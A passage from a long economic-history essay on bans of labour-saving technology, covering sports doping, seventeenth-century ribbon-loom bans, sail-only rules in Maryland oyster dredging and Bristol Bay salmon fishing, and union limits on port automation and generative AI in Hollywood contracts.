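The best-known argument for ending the ban comes from the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy and the sports physician Matthew Clayton, in *Why We Should Allow Performance Enhancing Drugs in Sport* (2004). They argue that the ban rewards cheats, punishes honest athletes, and leads athletes to use drugs without medical supervision. A ban also does not make competition equal. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won Olympic gold medals in the 1960s, had a rare inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than his rivals. Savulescu and his colleagues would permit reasonably safe drugs and test athletes' health instead. For example, officials would measure how much of an athlete's blood consists of red cells, rather than search for EPO, and exclude anyone above a safe limit.

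The argument for legalising doping because many athletes already cheat depends on how many do. *Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* (2025), a paper on the views of sports-medicine professionals, reports that promotional material for the Enhanced Games has assumed that a large proportion of athletes dope in secret. It counters that most athletes who compete under WADA's rules appear to be clean. Even the highest estimate for Daegu would mean that most athletes there had followed the rule, and legalisation would remove whatever protection the rule gives them.

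Health is the other main concern. Extra red cells carry more oxygen but also thicken the blood, which can contribute to clots, heart attacks and strokes. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review, treats cardiovascular harm as the main danger of EPO and similar drugs. A doctor's supervision would make a given dose safer, but if moderate doses were legal, athletes would still have a reason to take larger ones to gain an advantage.

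Cycling has tried something close to the health limit that Savulescu and colleagues propose. In 1997, when no test for EPO existed, the sport's governing body began barring riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50 percent of their blood. The limit probably prevented some of the most dangerous doses, but it also gave riders a target, and many took EPO until they were just below it. Some diluted their blood with salt water before a test. This was nominal compliance, and it favoured riders with naturally low red cell levels, who could raise them the most. A limit on legal drugs would need surprise tests and reporting rules much like the present ones, and finding the drug would no longer prove a violation.

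Thomas Murray, in *The Coercive Power of Drugs in Sports* (1983), made a different objection. Once some competitors use a drug, the others must choose between using it too, accepting a lower place and leaving the sport. Nobody forces them, but an athlete who has trained since childhood has few comparable alternatives. A ban therefore takes some freedom from athletes who want to use the drug but protects some freedom for those who don't. Without a ban, the reluctant athletes who took the drug would also gain very little for the risk, because their rivals would be using it too.

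Supporters of legalisation can answer that sport already puts this kind of pressure on people. Gymnasts and boxers accept serious risks in training because their rivals do, and few people want to ban hard training. This reply works only for drugs that are no more dangerous than the risks athletes already accept, which is why Savulescu and colleagues limit their proposal to safe ones. It is also much weaker for children, who begin serious training in some sports before they are ten. In East Germany, where doping was state policy from the 1970s, coaches gave steroids to teenage girls and told them the pills were vitamins. Many of these athletes developed lasting health problems, and German courts convicted some of the officials responsible. Even a sport that allowed drugs for adults would have to ban them for juniors and catch coaches who gave them to juniors anyway.

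## Ribbon looms and sailing boats: bans on better equipment in commercial trades

A sports federation can exclude anyone who breaks its rules, but a town that bans a machine usually cannot stop people elsewhere from using it and selling what they make. In the seventeenth century, several European governments banned a loom that wove many ribbons at once. Much later, Maryland's oyster dredgers and the commercial salmon fishermen of Bristol Bay, Alaska, had to work under sail although engines were available. The loom bans applied to only some of the producers supplying the market, while each sail rule applied to nearly everyone who fished the same water.

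### The ribbon loom

On an ordinary loom, a weaver made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, also called the engine loom or ribbon mill, moved a row of small shuttles together, so one person could weave several ribbons at once. It would have been hard to hide from a guild inspector in a town workshop. One from 1776 in the Historisches Museum Basel is two metres high and 2.4 metres wide. But a finished ribbon gave a buyer little sign of which loom had made it.

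According to a famous story, the ribbon loom first appeared in Danzig (now Gdańsk) in the late sixteenth century. The city council supposedly feared that it would put weavers out of work, so it suppressed the machine and had the inventor secretly killed. The Italian abbot Secondo Lancellotti seems to have been the first to print this, in a book published in Venice in 1636. He was repeating what a Danzig man called Anton Möller was supposed to have seen about 50 years earlier. Karl Marx later retold the story in *Capital*. Because Lancellotti's account is late hearsay, it is poor evidence of a murder and not much better evidence of a ban.

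Later restrictions are better established, although many accounts take their dates from Johann Beckmann, an eighteenth-century historian of inventions, so their agreement adds little evidence. Ribbon weavers in Leiden protested against the loom, and the Dutch authorities restricted it for several decades before allowing it under conditions in 1661. Charles I banned it in England in 1638, but Londoners were still using it in 1675, when weavers rioted and destroyed many of the machines. In the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German states, Leopold I prohibited the loom in 1685 and Charles VI renewed the ban in 1719, probably because people had not obeyed it.

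Basel had left the Empire's jurisdiction in 1648, so neither edict applied there. Refugees from the Netherlands and France had started the city's silk-ribbon trade early in the century. Around 1670 its weavers rebuilt a loom from Haarlem, and according to the museum this finally gave them an advantage over their French competitors. Cottage weavers in the surrounding countryside operated the looms, and Basel eventually became Europe's leading producer of silk ribbon.

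A guild in a German town that kept the loom out was therefore in the same position as producers A and B once an outsider had the tool. Its members could stop one another from using the loom, but they could not stop merchants from buying cheaper ribbon elsewhere. An imperial ban was meant to increase coverage, but it relied on dozens of princes and city councils for enforcement, and each stood to gain if its own weavers had the loom and its neighbours' did not. In Prussia's *Edict* of 18 July 1749, Frederick II ordered the braid-makers' guilds not to turn journeymen away merely because they were unwilling to work on the mills. The order implies that such mills were already running in one of the Empire's largest states.

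### How much the guilds blocked

Adam Smith called guilds a conspiracy against the public in 1776, and the French revolutionaries abolished them in 1791. Historians long treated this sequence as proof that guilds had outlived their usefulness, according to the introduction to *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400–1800* (Epstein and Prak). But the economic historian S. R. Epstein (2006) doubted that guilds seeking privileges for their members had held technical progress close to zero before 1800, and emphasised their role in passing on skills. Masters trained apprentices, and journeymen who moved from town to town took new techniques with them.

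In *Rehabilitating the guilds*, Ogilvie (2008) defended a study of German guilds against Epstein's criticism and concluded that guilds had harmed quality, skills and innovation. In this view, guilds existed to secure extra income for their members, and they shared some of it with rulers in return for enforcing their privileges. Customers paid higher prices, and people excluded from a trade, including many women, lost work. Some of the loss benefited nobody. Ogilvie also rejects the argument that guilds must have been useful because they lasted for centuries. An institution can survive because it serves people with the power to protect it, even if it harms everyone else. Epstein died in 2007, before the reply appeared.

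Guild weavers opposed the ribbon loom and rulers banned it for them, but it spread anyway. *Craft guilds and technological change* (Pfister 2008), a study of the loom, finds that guilds even helped it spread by training the skilled workers it needed, including some who personally resisted it. Still, the loom's success does not show that the bans were harmless. If a ban in one town moves the work to Basel, Europe still gets its ribbons, while the town loses trade and its customers pay more in the meantime. Basel's rural weavers also worked outside the guilds, which fits Ogilvie's finding that industry flourished where guilds decayed.

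Merchants in the guilds usually favoured labour-saving inventions and skilled artisans usually opposed them, according to Francesca Trivellato's chapter on Venice in Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008). Venetian silk makers responded to foreign competition by moving towards luxury cloth and cheaper fashionable goods such as light veils and stockings, but the number of silk looms at work in the city still fell from 1,416 in 1705 to 1,128 in 1751. The glassblowers' guild, by contrast, grew from 162 masters in 1674 to more than 250 a century later, although many had no work.

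Resistance could last much longer when it had legal authority behind it. VoxEU's *Unleashing growth* contrasts the guilds, many of which kept out new technology for much of the medieval period, with the Luddites, English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s. The Luddites had no legal power to forbid anything, and their campaign ended within six years, after the government sent 12,000 troops against them. Guilds, however, had authority only within the territory of a ruler who supported them.

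### Why slower boats can earn more

A fisherman with a faster boat takes fish that others would have caught, whereas a weaver with a faster loom uses up nothing that other weavers need. Suppose ten boats share a salmon run, and officials end each season once the fleet has caught 1,000 fish, which sell for $10 each. A sailing boat costs $300 a season, while a motor boat costs $450 and catches twice as much in the same time.

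| Fleet | Sales | Costs | Income per boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sailing boats | $10,000 | $3,000 | $700 |
| Ten motor boats | $10,000 | $4,500 | $550 |
| Five motor boats | $10,000 | $2,250 | $1,550 |

If one owner fits an engine while the other nine sail, that owner catches two-elevenths of the fish and earns about $1,370. An owner who keeps sailing while the other nine use engines earns only about $230. The owners therefore face the same dilemma as producers A and B. When all ten have engines, each earns $150 less than under sail, because they have paid for the engines but catch no more fish. A rule that forbids engines raises every owner's income without reducing the amount of fish buyers get.

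Slower boats may do even more good where nobody enforces a catch limit. Suppose a stock of *N* fish grows each year by

0.4 × N × (1 − N/10,000).

If sailing boats take 20 percent of the stock every year, the stock settles at 5,000 fish and the annual catch is 1,000. If engines raise the share to 30 percent, the catch rises to 1,500 in the first year, but the stock then shrinks towards 2,500 and the catch towards 750. Buyers are worse off too, because the faster fleet lands a quarter less fish in the long run.

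Both arguments assume that nobody else joins. With the catch fixed at 1,000 fish, a sailing boat that earns $700 will attract newcomers until there are about 33 boats, each barely covering its costs. Crutchfield and Pontecorvo (1969) made this objection to the rules of the Pacific salmon fishery in *Irrational Conservation*. They argued that when anyone may fish, higher prices only bring in more boats and higher costs, and officials respond by requiring even less efficient gear. The last row of the table shows their alternative, in which five motor boats catch the same fish for $750 less than ten sailing boats. A cap on the number of boats is therefore better for total income, but unlike a sail rule, it leaves half of the crews without a place.

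### Maryland's oyster dredgers

Maryland banned oyster dredging in 1820, after a similar ban in Virginia had driven New England's dredging fleet north. Maryland's own oystermen worked with hand tongs, which could not reach oysters below about 23 feet. *Sixteen Decades of Political Management of the Oyster Fishery* (Kennedy and Breisch, 1983) reports that the legislature legalised dredging again in 1865, with a licence and a closed season, but prohibited steam boats and steam machinery for harvesting. Demand was rising, and oystermen elsewhere envied Somerset County, whose residents had been allowed to use a small dredge since 1854. These pressures explain why the state permitted dredging but not why it excluded steam, and Kennedy and Breisch identify no group that lobbied for the steam ban. SpinSheet's *The Other Oyster War on the Chesapeake Bay* calls the ban a conservation measure that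 worked by making dredgers inefficient.

Many oystermen refused to buy licences. In 1867 the state let its comptroller charter a steamer for up to ten days at a time to inspect them, and when this achieved little, it spent $22,000 in 1868 on a permanent force, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Board of Public Works*. By 1894 the "Oyster Navy" had 120 men, two steamers and 19 smaller vessels. It had fought dredgers, sunk some of their boats with cannon and killed several people. Most of the fighting was over licences and other limits on dredging. The rule that dredgers use sail was easier to enforce, because a steam engine on open water is even harder to hide than a ribbon loom.

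The sail rule did not prevent the oysters' decline. The harvest peaked at about 15 million bushels in 1885 and had fallen to about 5 million by 1913, while dredgers were still working under sail. In the 1870s and 1880s, more than 1,000 dredge boats worked the dredging grounds, which yielded an average of 50 bushels an acre. By 1947, only 48 boats were left, and the same grounds yielded one bushel an acre. The law had slowed each boat but did not limit the number of boats. Kennedy and Breisch also describe oystermen taking young oysters and packers selling the shells for roads and chicken grit instead of returning them to the beds, where new oysters need them to settle on.

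Scientists recommended private oyster farms on rented ground, which had revived the industry in New England. Most oystermen strongly opposed them, fearing that packing companies would take over the grounds and turn independent workers into employees. In 1904 the state senate rejected a farming bill by 14 votes to 13, although the 13 supporters represented 873,628 people and the 14 opponents only 316,322. When a bill passed in 1906, its opponents had added restrictions that limited farmers to hand tongs. In 1912 the legislature let farmers use dredges but not powered equipment, and in 1914 it made new leases easy to block. Whatever the reason for the original ban on steam, limits on equipment had become a way for established oystermen to hold back competitors within the state.

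Dredge boats in Maryland still may not fish with an engine of their own, but they can lower a small motor boat, called a push boat, behind the stern to drive them. This permission seems slightly older than 1967, the date histories usually give, because the Maryland General Assembly extended an existing act, due to expire in March 1967, that allowed push boats on Mondays and Tuesdays. The act excluded the waters of two counties and let officials cap the total catch on days when push boats were allowed.

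Chesapeake Quarterly reported that over one recent decade most captains had gone out only on days when they could use the push boat. The 2005 code still limited its use to two days a week (*Maryland Natural Resources Section 4-1013*, Justia), and the current statute allows up to three (CounselStack). The sail rule, which once determined how dredgers fished, now mainly limits how often they fish. By 2000 the state had also authorised other boats to dredge entirely under power in certain zones, with a daily limit of 12 bushels per person and 24 per boat (*Laws of Maryland*, 2000). Those limits restrict the catch directly, which the sail rule never did.

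The first power days did not lead to an obvious collapse. Maryland's share of the US oyster catch rose from 18 percent in 1962 to 31 percent in 1975. Engines may have contributed little to this increase, because the state had begun rebuilding the beds with old shell in 1961 and was soon adding about 5 million bushels a year. Maryland's share could also have risen because harvests fell elsewhere.

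### Salmon under sail in Bristol Bay

Motor boats were already fishing in Bristol Bay when the US government banned them. Rich and Ball, in *Statistical Review of the Alaska Salmon Fisheries*, record that the regulations of 16 December 1922 allowed motor boats that had fished that year to continue in 1923 and prohibited them afterwards. The ban then lasted for 27 seasons. It applied to the whole bay, and a 1924 act of Congress gave the Secretary of Commerce authority over all of Alaska's fisheries, so no neighbouring government could allow motor boats on the same grounds.

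The canneries supported the rule. They owned the sailing boats, chose the crews and towed them to the fishing grounds. In *When Sailboats Ruled Bristol Bay*, Troll explains that the boats were cheap and caught enough fish to fill the cans. They also kept fishermen dependent on the canneries, since someone with a motor boat could have fished alone. In 1950 the canneries argued that engines would deplete the salmon and attract fishermen from other regions, who would spend their earnings elsewhere. But salmon packers in other parts of Alaska were defending fish traps, large mazes of wire and netting that at their peak took two-thirds of the territory's salmon. If the packers had thought slow fishing essential, they would not have fought for the most efficient gear available. Low costs and control over labour explain both positions better than conservation does.

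Most fishermen wanted engines, mainly for safety. A sailing boat stranded on a sandbar could overturn when the tide came in, and a storm on 5 July 1948 killed at least five men. KDLG's *Bristol Bay honors 75th anniversary of the end of commercial sailboat fishery* (2026) credits the fishermen's unions with getting the federal government's attention after these deaths. Alaska's own fisheries department, founded in 1949, argued that the sail requirement could not "be justified on conservation grounds", according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Starbound*. But one fisherman, John Nicholson, opposed engines because "every Tom, Dick and Harry might fish".

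On 7 March 1950 the government announced that from 1951 it would allow motors in boats under 32 feet long. The Fish and Wildlife Service's *Alaska Commercial Fishery Regulations Revised for 1950* (1950) reported that some people expected engines to threaten the salmon, while others pointed out that the fleet was already efficient because so many vessels were towing the sailing boats. The service decided that it now had enough staff and scientific knowledge to protect the salmon whatever boats people used. It delayed the change by a year to give everyone time to prepare.

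Troll estimates that 86 motor boats and 631 sailing boats fished in 1951. A year later there were 895 motor boats and 223 sailing boats. The total had grown by 56 percent, so Nicholson was right about the newcomers. By the mid-1950s the sailing boats had disappeared. Alaska did not limit newcomers until 1973, when the legislature created the Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission to control fishing permits.

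Salmon catches were poor in the years after engines arrived, and in 1959 federal managers ordered the whole bay closed before President Eisenhower agreed to a small fishery. These poor catches don't show that the sail rule had been protecting the fish, because Alaska's total catch had been falling since 1936, when the bay's fleet was still under sail, and from 1952 Japanese fleets also caught many of the bay's salmon on the high seas. Around Kodiak, another Alaskan fishing area, average sockeye harvests fell from 3.2 million fish a year in the 1900s to about 390,000 in the 1950s, according to *The Commercial Salmon Fishery in Alaska*.

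The recovery is stronger evidence that salmon runs can survive motorized fishing. The Daily World reported that in one recent season 56.7 million sockeye returned to Bristol Bay and fishermen with motors caught 41.2 million, leaving about 15 million. It was the eleventh year in a row with a run of more than 50 million. Federal law had required half of each run to escape upriver since 1924, but for decades hardly anyone counted the fish. Once managers could count the run and close the fishery in time, they no longer needed slow boats to protect the salmon.

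The 32-foot limit is still in force, although Alaska's Board of Fisheries voted in 1979 to abolish it from 1982. The Board mainly wanted larger boats to deliver fish in better condition, according to Cook's *Testimony to House Resources Committee on CSHB 784*. Owners have found ways around the limit. Enforcement papers from the State of Alaska describe oversized anchor rollers at the bow, baskets made of sealed tubing that help the boat float, and structures behind the stern that effectively lengthen the hull. Some of these additions breach the regulations outright, but the owners' aim is a boat that officially measures 32 feet and works like a longer one. Although anyone on the dock can see the additions, owners who follow the rule properly are at a disadvantage.

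### Control of the water and control of the market

The fishery bans applied to everyone who worked the same grounds, whereas a ribbon town's ban did not bind its competitors. Basel's weavers could take customers from a town that banned the loom, but nobody outside Maryland's jurisdiction could legally dredge its oyster beds with steam, and nobody could legally bring a motor boat into Bristol Bay. The Japanese fleet was still a serious gap in coverage because salmon, unlike oysters, migrate. The United States controlled the whole bay but not the ocean where the salmon spent much of their lives, so boats it did not govern could catch the fish that American boats left in the water.

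A community that completely controls a fishing ground still does not control the price of fish. Maryland's share of the US oyster catch fell from 39 percent in the late nineteenth century to 17 percent by 1929. Northern states with private farms were already harvesting three times as many oysters per acre in the 1880s. Some of Baltimore's packing houses moved south to be near better supplies. Salmon fishermen now compete with fish farms, which produce about 80 percent of the salmon people eat, according to craigmedred.news' *Alaska’s Kenai kings are on the chopping block* (2024).

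If outside producers halve the price in the earlier example to $5, ten sailing boats still earn more than ten motor boats, $200 each against $50. Competition has made them all poorer, but engines are still no better for the fleet as a whole because they catch no extra fish. At $2.50, the sailing fleet loses money while five motor boats still make a small profit. Outside competition therefore does less damage to a rule that limits the catch than to one that makes the catch more expensive, and the loom bans only made production more expensive. Bristol Bay's canneries could accept sail for 27 seasons, although other Alaskan fisheries had engines and traps, because sailing boats were the cheap option for the canneries. Fishermen bore much of the remaining burden through hard labour and danger.

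Maryland's oystermen kept their restrictions longer, while their industry shrank. Competitors in other states could take their customers but had no say in Maryland's legislature. The tidewater counties had more seats there than their population justified until 1964, when the US Supreme Court required a fairer distribution.

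## Dockworkers and screenwriters: limits on machines won by contract

Maryland's oystermen relied on a legislature to keep engines out of their trade. A strong union can sometimes win a similar limit from employers. If every major employer in an industry signs the same contract, none can undercut the others by installing a forbidden machine. Employers who made such a pact among themselves would risk prosecution for collusion, but US antitrust law largely exempts terms they negotiate with a union.

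The penalty for breaking the contract is usually a strike. In the two-producer example, a firm that adopted the tool alone earned 14 per period instead of 10. A strike that closes the firm for one period costs it 14, which cancels the extra profit from three and a half periods. Strikers lose their wages too, so the threat works best where a stoppage hurts the employer quickly, as it does at ports, where ships and cargo cannot wait long. Union members can also detect violations easily because they work beside the machines every day.

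### The Pacific coast bargain of 1960

In the 1950s, dockworkers still moved most cargo by hand. On the US Pacific coast, their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had won rules that limited the size of each load and set the number of men in a gang. Some rules required dockworkers to rehandle cargo that had arrived ready to load. In some gangs, half the men rested while the other half worked.

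The union gave up most of these rules in October 1960. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could change their methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men. Cargo that arrived on pallets could go straight to the ship. The basic gang became eight men, plus a boss in some ports, and employers had to add four men to load cargo by hand or two to unload it by hand. The union kept a ban on "speed up", meaning an excessive workload for any individual, and dockworkers kept the exclusive right to move cargo on the docks.

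In return, the employers agreed to add $5 million a year for five and a half years to a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. The fund covered early retirement and other benefits, and it guaranteed weekly pay to workers whose hours fell because of the new methods. The guarantee did not apply when hours fell because trade was poor, and if the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of their annual payment.

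Cargo handled per hour rose quickly over the next few years. Much of the early gain came from smaller gangs and larger loads, because few ships on the coast carried containers yet. Trade also grew, partly because of military shipments to Vietnam, so there was enough work and the fund never had to pay the wage guarantee. In 1966 the union and the employers divided about $13 million of unspent money among the registered men.

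Containers later made the bargain look less favourable to the union. By 1980 the Pacific ports moved far more cargo than in 1960 with fewer hours of labour. In 1971 the union struck for the first time since 1948, and two of the main issues were a guarantee of a full week's pay and the right to pack and unpack containers. But it did not try to restore the old rules, and in later contracts it allowed further changes in exchange for benefits. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry 2022), a study for the employers, describes how the union accepted digital technology in 2002, after a dispute that closed the ports for 11 days, and robot-operated terminals in 2008. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* quotes a clause in which both sides accept that robotics "will replace a certain number of equipment operators". Union members received the work of maintaining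 and repairing the machines.

Those who stayed in the trade have done well. Nacht and Henry put the average earnings of a full-time ILWU worker at about $195,000 a year, and eligible members who cannot find full-time work receive up to 40 hours' pay a week until they retire. The registered workforce grew by 52 percent between 2002 and 2021 as imports increased. These figures show that a union can give up a restriction without losing its bargaining power, provided that its members can still shut the ports. They do not show that selling the work rules created jobs, since growth in trade could have created even more under the old rules.

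The 1960 bargain's guarantee covered only men who were already fully registered, much as Cochrane's sales certificates would have rewarded established farmers. The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach still have more than 10,000 "casual" dockworkers, according to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2024). Casuals often wait years to register. Until then, they get work only when there is enough of it, and they have no union vote or medical benefits. If a machine reduces the demand for labour, they are likely to lose work first.

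### What the East and Gulf coast contract forbids

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which has resisted automation more firmly. It struck for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay, and reached an agreement on automation in January 2025. Nearly 99 percent of those voting approved the contract that February, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The contract runs from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2030 and raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63.

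The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), the employers' association, forbids remote-controlled cranes for unloading ships, as well as fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract already banned full automation, but employers had found plenty of ways to automate without breaking the ban. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, where yard cranes travel part of the way without human input. Workers then lift and place the containers by video link, so an employer can assign several cranes to one person, while a traditional terminal would need at least one operator per crane. Having one person watch many machines is enough to comply with a ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction".

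The new contract addresses this with a staffing rule for yard cranes installed after it was signed. Employers may operate these cranes remotely, but a union member must control the movement of containers to and from ships and trucks. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, each crane needs at least one operator. When it is serving only ships, the local union and employer negotiate the number. Cranes already in use, including those at Bayonne, keep their existing staffing. Before the text was public, Labor Notes had reported a promise of one extra job per semi-automated crane, including existing ones.

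Employers must also announce any new technology before they buy it. They and the local union then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes within another 30 days to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. The union can therefore delay a permitted machine and bargain over jobs, but it cannot block it indefinitely.

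An independent auditor can check how a terminal uses its technology, and a terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day. At the top wage of $54 an hour that took effect on 1 October 2026, the fine equals the wages for about 23 eight-hour shifts, ignoring overtime and benefits. A large terminal that replaced more than 23 shifts a day could pay the fine and still save money. The union may also stop work if a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

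### Whether automated ports are more productive

The ILA's restriction would be hard to sustain if it made American ports much less efficient than their rivals. The evidence on whether it does is mixed, partly because researchers define productivity differently.

Nacht and Henry compared two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach with the conventional ones nearby. From January 2020 to February 2022, the automated terminals handled 44 percent more containers per acre, and at times about twice as many per hour of dock labour. Paid hours at the automated terminals were 31.5 percent higher in 2021 than in 2015, before automation, while hours at the other terminals rose 13.9 percent. Nacht and Henry conclude that automation added work. But the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled, so each container needed at least a third less labour than before. If some of the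 extra cargo would otherwise have gone to neighbouring terminals, part of the gain in hours was work moved from those terminals.

The ILWU paid for a study that reached the opposite conclusion. According to SupplyChainBrain, the research organisation Economic Roundtable found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated some 650 of about 13,000 jobs, or nearly 5 percent. Both studies could be right about the numbers, because hours can rise at a busy terminal and still be lower than they would have been without the machines.

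Researchers without an obvious stake in the dispute are more sceptical about speed and cost. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports that the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, found automated ports "generally not more productive" than conventional ones. ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals* summarises a later review that found that automated terminals had so far been less productive but expected better technology to change this. For *Port Infrastructure* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, interviewed 34 ports, companies, unions and other organisations. Two terminal operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, contrary to their expectations. Others said it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover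 the cost, by which time the machines might be worn out.

Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2022), in *Container Terminal Automation*, surveyed 32 of the world's 63 automated terminals and found that most of the benefits their operators had expected materialised. The respondents had often made or inherited very expensive decisions to automate, so they had reason to defend them. But even they reported slightly smaller labour savings than they had hoped for in the United States and Europe.

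The findings conflict less than they seem to, because an automated crane can stack containers closer together and need fewer workers while moving each box more slowly. Such a crane is valuable in a port with no room to expand but a poor investment in one with spare land. The ban on full automation therefore probably costs most East Coast terminals much less than the comparison with Rotterdam or Singapore suggests. This makes the ban a weaker test of whether communities can keep refusing a technology than the ribbon loom, which let one weaver do the work of several, though the test will become stronger if port robots improve.

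### Cargo that can go to another port

A container bound for a shop in Los Angeles will probably arrive through southern California whatever the dockworkers charge, but one bound for Chicago can also travel through Canada or an East Coast port. Nacht and Henry cite estimates from 2020 that, for inland cargo, Canadian ports were up to $600 cheaper per container and East and Gulf Coast ports up to $1,000 cheaper. The U.S. Pacific ports had been losing this business for years.

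Nacht and Henry use these losses to argue for automation, but their argument doesn't fit well with where the cargo went. The ILWU had accepted robot terminals in 2008, and some of the cargo moved to coasts where the ILA still forbade them. Rail rates, congestion, fear of strikes and the wider Panama Canal, which opened in 2016, evidently mattered more to shippers than whether a terminal had robots.

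Within its own territory, the ILA uses its contract to close most gaps in coverage. Its members may refuse to unload any ship whose owner has not signed, which would be very costly for a shipping line that serves several American ports. Some gaps have remained, as in Charleston, South Carolina, where non-union state employees have operated the cranes while union members did maintenance and clerical work. However, the UCLA Labor Center reports that a new terminal there was expected to use only union labour.

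Foreign competition has had a clearer effect on the fees that the ILA collects. Containers let factories and warehouses pack cargo that dockworkers once handled piece by piece. Since 1960 shipping companies have paid a "container royalty" to compensate them, originally up to $1 a ton. With later charges for health care and other benefits, the total had reached $5.10 a ton by 2012. In 2015 the two sides cut it to 55 cents for cargo travelling between the Caribbean region and certain ports in Florida and along the Gulf, because customers there had alternatives and the full charge made it harder for companies using ILA labour to compete. They kept the full charge elsewhere.

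### What the screenwriters won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the studios. Guild members struck for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023), and limits on generative AI became one of their best-known demands. The resulting contract allows both studios and writers to use AI, contrary to the headline of Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, which reproduced the Guild's summary of the contract.

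The clauses mainly protect writers' credit and pay. An AI system cannot count as a writer, and its output cannot count as source material, as a novel does when a writer adapts it. Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a first draft and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without these clauses, a studio could generate a poor first draft with AI and hire a writer to fix it for $40,000. The clauses require the studio to pay the writer $100,000 and give them credit for an original script. The studio may still want the AI draft for its ideas.

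A studio must tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. It cannot require them to use a program such as ChatGPT, but they may use one if the studio agrees. The Guild also reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is unlawful or breaks the contract.

None of this limits how much a writer who uses AI can produce. If one person can do the work of three, a studio can hire fewer people and still pay each of them what the contract requires. A staffing rule in the 2023 contract does more to prevent this, although it is not about AI. It set a minimum number of writers for most television series, usually three to six depending on the number of episodes, unless one person writes the whole series. Like the rule on crane operators, it makes employers hire people whether or not a machine could do some of their work.

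### The 2026 negotiations

When that contract expired, writers were in a weaker position, with fewer jobs and a health fund running short of money. WGA (2026) describes the health fund as a key focus of the talks, which produced $280 million in new contributions from the companies over four years. The new contract keeps all the AI protections from 2023 and requires more streaming and pay-television series to employ two writers, besides the head writer, during production. On 24 April, WGA (2026) announced that 90 percent of those voting had approved the contract, which lasts until 1 May 2030.

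The main addition on AI requires a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system to notify the Guild in writing. The Guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for the writers, but the company can license the work without the Guild's consent and without paying them. The notice gives writers information they could use in later bargaining or in court. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

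Actors have different protections because a studio can copy a person's face or voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, also struck in 2023 and won a rule requiring studios to get an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica. If the replica performs scenes that the actor could have performed in person, the studio generally pays the actor for the days the work would have taken. Studios must notify the union and bargain with it before they use a wholly artificial character in place of a human performer. Early in 2026, the union considered asking for a fee whenever a studio did so, which people called the "Tilly tax" after an AI-generated character named Tilly Norwood. The fee would have worked much like a container royalty. Ulaby (2026) reported that the actors' talks were still in progress when the writers settled in April.

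There is little public evidence on whether studios keep these promises. The clearest dispute comes from video games, which have separate contracts. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the federal labour board over an AI-generated voice for Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite*. The union could easily discover this use because millions of players could hear the voice. The family of the late James Earl Jones, the original voice, had agreed to it, but SAG-AFTRA objected that the company had replaced human performers' work without first notifying the union and giving it a chance to bargain.

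A script is much harder to check. An executive can rewrite an AI draft in an afternoon and present it as notes, and a writer with a deadline can use a chatbot without asking. Neither leaves a reliable trace in the finished text, and both people may prefer to keep quiet. Studios have some reason to keep people involved, because US law doesn't grant copyright to work without a human author. But a copyright claim could require far less human writing than writers do now.

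### Producers that never signed

Hollywood's unions have less control over their market than dockworkers have over a harbour. The writers' contract binds only the companies that signed it. It does not cover most foreign productions, and much American animation is covered by another union's contract or by none. Streaming services can order series abroad or buy finished films from producers who never signed, and viewers may not notice or care.

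The Guild forbids its members to write for companies that have not signed its contract. This puts pressure on an ordinary new studio, which needs experienced writers and will usually sign to get them, but not on a firm that plans to make films with AI and hardly any writers. Like the outsider in the two-producer example, such a firm can use the tool freely and sell to the same audience. The studios that signed are as exposed to this competition as the writers are. How much business the firm can take from them depends on whether people will watch its films.

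### Keeping the job or setting its price

Suppose a crane operator costs $800 a shift and a machine that could do the job costs $500. If the union charges a fee of $200 for each shift the machine works, the employer pays $700 and still saves $100 by replacing the operator. The fee compensates the workers but doesn't preserve the job. To preserve it, the fee would have to be more than $300, or more than $500 if the machine's cost fell to $300 a shift. A fixed payment like the one in 1960 has even less effect on the decision, because the employer owes the same amount however many machines it buys.

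If a rule instead requires an operator, the employer pays the $800 with or without the machine, so the machine is worth buying only if it brings some other benefit, such as fitting more containers on the same land. The rule keeps the job even when the machine becomes very cheap, but a cheaper machine also increases what the employer would save by getting rid of the rule. The ILA's staffing minimum and the writers' minimum for television series are rules of this kind. Container royalties and payments for digital replicas set a price, while the writers' rule on first drafts removes one way of using AI to cut a fee.

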